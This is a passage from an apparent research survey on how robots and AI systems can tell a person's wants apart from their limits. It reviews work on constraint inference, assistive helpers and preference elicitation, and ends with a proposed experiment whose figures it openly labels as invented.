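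Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. Hwang and colleagues measured how far the paths each method chose fell short of the best available path. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method when the masks came from the language model, and 59.4% smaller when the masks were perfect.

These results show that a sentence can direct a robot's attention and considerably reduce the demonstrations it needs, but not that a sentence can separate a want from a limit. The researchers generated the simulated instructions from the same preferences that defined the reward, so the instructions were not distorted by embarrassment or by people's mistakes about their own reasons. The experts demonstrated preferences they had been given, not their own. The system also had a description of the robot and its surroundings, and did not have to work out what the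 person was unable to do.

If people did have limits, the clarification step could mislead the robot. Suppose a person moves the mug by a longer path because a stiff shoulder makes the direct one painful, and says "Go this way". The language model can explain the detour only by the objects in the scene, so it may infer that the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop. The robot would then take the same detour, although it could follow the direct path without difficulty.

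### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, a computer uses people's behaviour to try to learn a rule they obey. For example, the operators of a power network might avoid certain settings for safety reasons that nobody wrote down. A new controller could improve on their work only if it learned to avoid the same settings.

The standard model has a reward r, which people try to maximise, and a cost c, whose total they must keep below some level. Most methods convert the cost into a penalty and model people as maximising r − λc. The computer then has to run three nested searches, for the cost function, the weight λ and the best behaviour.

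Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the search for λ is unnecessary if every multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. A cost of 3 with a weight of 2 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1, so the cost function can absorb the weight. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the whole problem becomes ordinary reward inference. The computer infers a single function

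f = r − c

and subtracts the known reward to find the cost. On a collection of simulated control tasks, the simpler method did as well as more complicated ones or better.

The method needs to know r, because f alone doesn't determine how much of it is a want and how much a constraint. For any function h,

(r + h) − (c + h) = r − c

so adding the same amount to both changes nothing that the computer can observe. Suppose a driver's behaviour suggests that crossing a toll bridge has a value of −8. The driver may dislike the bridge by 8 and face no constraint, or may like the view by 5 and face a constraint worth 13. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the researcher already has the reward. For the carless town, that would mean knowing how much each household wants a car before trying to find out what stops it. Their method does not use statements.

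Their constraints are also not quite limits in the sense used so far, since an expert who avoids a dangerous setting could have chosen it. Treating a real limit as a penalty causes the same problem as the shortcut for unavailable cars, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also examines whether ordinary reward inference can replace constraint inference.

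According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), earlier methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the task reward is available or by collecting separate labels for performance and safety. These labels are a kind of statement, and they help to separate a reward from a constraint, but the constraint concerns what a machine should not do rather than what a person cannot do.

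Another approach uses differences between people. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) looks for hard limits that everybody shares, while allowing people's wants to differ. If commuters, tourists and lorry drivers all avoid the same bridge, it is more likely to be closed than unpopular. This approach helps much less with money, which limits some households and not others.

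### Helpers that watch people struggle

Some simulated robots have to infer a person's goals and abilities at the same time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, built one for a virtual kitchen. The simulated person has six abilities, including how high they can reach, how much they can lift and whether they can open things. The robot estimates the goal g and the abilities η from what it has observed, o, and chooses its action a accordingly:

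P(a | o) = Σ P(a | g, η, o) × P(g, η | o)

Like the choice-set formula, this method sums over combinations of wants and limits. The robot earned 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if the person could have managed without help, so its score depended on learning which goals the person needed help with.

The full system completed 48% of tasks, compared with 59% for a different planning method that knew the person's true goal. A simpler version succeeded 42% of the time with information about the person's abilities and 37% without it, a difference of 19 runs out of 420 that could be chance. The person never spoke, but in training the researchers gave the robot the person's true goals and abilities, which a robot in a real home would not have. Asking people what they find difficult could supply some of that information.

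*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar problem with more realistic vision. Its simulated people include a child who can reach no higher than 1.5 metres and a wheelchair user who may be blocked by furniture. A helper follows the person, works out what they are collecting and helps to carry it, again without the person saying anything.

When the objects were in high places, the child alone moved 30% of them. With a helper based on GPT-4, the share rose to 38%, and a helper that knew the goal and could identify every object raised it to 49%. Only 29% of what the GPT-4 helper carried was something the child wanted, the same as for a helper that acted at random. The GPT-4 helper did much better in a shopping task (74% against 34%). The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and newer models might infer goals more accurately.

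Du and colleagues scored the helpers on goals and deliveries, but not on whether they identified the person's limits. In the task with furniture in the way, the wheelchair user working alone delivered only 7% of the objects. With the GPT-4 helper, this rose to 42%. Helpers based on language models often carried objects themselves instead of clearing a path, so a helper can score fairly well without removing the limit that caused the difficulty.

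Both simulations also make limits easier to see than they often are in real life. The simulated person reaches for the high shelf and fails, which shows that they wanted something and could not get it. A real person who knows the shelf is too high may not try. Similarly, an observer in the carless town may never see anyone try to get a car.

Robots also have to account for perceived limits. *MindHelper* (2026) tests whether a robot can tell when a false belief is hindering someone. In one example, a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, and the robot fetches it from the fridge. The robot can tell what he wants from his search. If he had wrongly believed there were no apples in the house, he might not have searched, and the robot would have had to ask what he wanted.

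Researchers can also build a richer model of human error, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews two ways to do this. They can list the biases they know about, but the list may be incomplete. They can also have the computer learn biases and preferences together, but this runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that different explanations can fit the behaviour equally well. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, which would favour some explanations over others. That assumption may be sensible, but it concerns mental limits and is little help in identifying external ones, such as a lack of money.

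### Preferences in words

Language can help even when a person says nothing, because a computer can put its guesses about what the person wants into words. In Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues' *PREDICT* (2024), a language model writes down a preference, uses it to attempt the task and compares the attempt with what the user did. If they differ, it revises the preference, up to three times. It then drops preferences that the user's other behaviour doesn't support. In a grid game, the method did 66.2% better than directly imitating users, and in writing tasks it did 41.0% better than an earlier language-based method.

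In the grid game, simulated users sometimes pick up an object they don't care about because it lies on their route. The written record doesn't show this reason, so the language model may classify the object as something they want. Checking several examples helps if the routes vary, but if a household always faces the same limit, the effect of that limit could look like a consistent preference.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, measured how much it helps to have a preference in words. A model watched three demonstrations, then planned a new household task for the same simulated user. The errors below are for preferences about where things go and how to handle them. They count the actions somebody would have to add, remove or replace to correct the plan.

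| What the model used to make the plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | GPT-5.5, from written records |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 8.72 | 6.07 |
| A preference it had inferred and put into words | 4.28 | 2.41 |
| The true preference in words | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Putting the inferred preference into words more than halved the error, and supplying the true preference removed nearly all of the rest. A user who described their preference clearly and honestly would provide the same information as the last row, so asking could help a lot. It would help less with preferences about the order of tasks, where GPT-5.5's error was 12.48 with the inferred preference and 9.77 with the true one.

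The benchmark varies what people prefer, but not what they can do. If a user left food on the counter because the fridge was broken, a model that inferred only preferences might describe this limit as a want, in a clear statement such as "keeps food on the counter", and then leave food on the counter in the next kitchen.

### Systems that ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had language models question people about what they wanted, an approach known as GATE. Later work includes *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) and *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which concerns the loosely defined attributes people use to describe what they like. *Let Me Clarify* cites two direct successors to GATE. STaR-GATE trains language models to ask clarifying questions, and TO-GATE also has them summarise the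 answers.

Robots can combine spoken answers or comments with physical evidence. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a person corrects a machine by hand while explaining the correction, and the system uses both to update its estimate of the reward. The paper reports large reductions in error in simulation, and that people in two user studies preferred the resulting behaviour. *PARAssist* (2026) uses observations of a person to interpret ambiguous requests, though its user studies are still to come. In these systems, words mainly help to decide which of several possible wants or intentions a person has.

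Sometimes the designers already know a user's limits. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) covers how fast people with paralysis want a robot to move, how often they want it to notify them and how close they want it to come. The system does not need to infer from their behaviour that they cannot fetch a pan themselves.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) separates wants from limits most cleanly, but its scenarios state the limits, so they don't have to be inferred from the answers. The researchers wrote six scenarios with fixed constraints, such as a one-week deadline, and 18 questions about preferences that the scenarios left open. For each question they prepared four pieces of advice. Each of two possible preferences had one piece that met the constraints and one that broke a constraint. For example, one piece respects a wish to install something oneself but recommends a product that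 takes two weeks to arrive. Researchers could use this design to score wants and limits separately.

Systems that use people's statements mostly take those people's limits as given, while systems that infer limits use only behaviour. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a person's statement helps a machine decide if something is missing because the person doesn't want it or because a limit prevents it. Such an experiment may still exist, since the relevant work is spread across several fields and uses different names for the same problem.

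### A proposal for the missing experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and its figures are invented. It starts with simulated homes that lack things for different reasons. One household has no car because it doesn't want one, another because it can't afford one, and a third for both reasons. Like Shah and colleagues' robot, a computer observes only the finished home, but it must treat the household's limits as unknown. It then offers to supply some of the missing things.

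In one version, the computer gets no further information. In another, it can ask each household one question. If θ stands for the household's wants, L for its limits, s₀ for the state of the home and m for the answer, then

P(θ, L | s₀, m) ∝ P(s₀ | θ, L) × P(m | θ, L) × P(θ, L)

The middle factor on the right is the speaker model, and it drops out when no question is asked. If both explanations make an empty driveway equally likely, only the answer or prior knowledge can distinguish them.

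The score should depend on which lacks the computer offers to remedy. If a welcome offer earns one point and an unwelcome one loses two, the computer should make an offer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being welcome. Suppose that, of 60 carless households, 30 are limited and 30 are unwilling, and that the computer knows these totals but not which group each household belongs to.

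| Share who say "we cannot afford it" | What the computer assumes | Offers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | Half are limited | 0 | 0 |
| 80% of limited, 10% of unwilling | The true percentages | 27, of which 24 are welcome | 18 |
| 50% of limited, 30% of unwilling | The true percentages | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of limited, 30% of unwilling | 80% and 10% | 24, of which 15 are welcome | −3 |

A computer that knew every household's true reason would score 30. In the last row, a computer with a wrong speaker model does worse by asking than by not asking. The experiment should therefore include computers with both right and wrong speaker models.

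When a home lacks several things, the computer also has to choose which one to ask about. If a household says it can't afford a car, money may also explain why it has no washing machine, so one answer can improve several offers. The experimenter could compare "Why don't you have one?" with "Would you have one if you could?" The second question should lead to fewer unwelcome offers to households that neither want a car nor could pay for one. Another version could replace the question with a second snapshot of the same home a year later, to test whether asking works better than looking again.

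Simulation can show how accurate people's answers need to be, but measuring their actual accuracy would take a second stage with real people, because in a simulation the experimenter writes the rule that produces the answers. Volunteers could privately rank 20 pieces of furniture, with a chance of winning one they ranked highly, and then furnish a room from a shop. The experimenter would randomly mark some pieces as sold out and give some volunteers a smaller budget. The computer would have access only to the finished room, and would ask the volunteer one question and offer to add a piece. The private rankings and the shop's records would show whether the volunteer had wanted that piece and been unable to get it. But the volunteers would have lived with their limits for only an hour or so, so the test could not reveal wants that people give up over many years.
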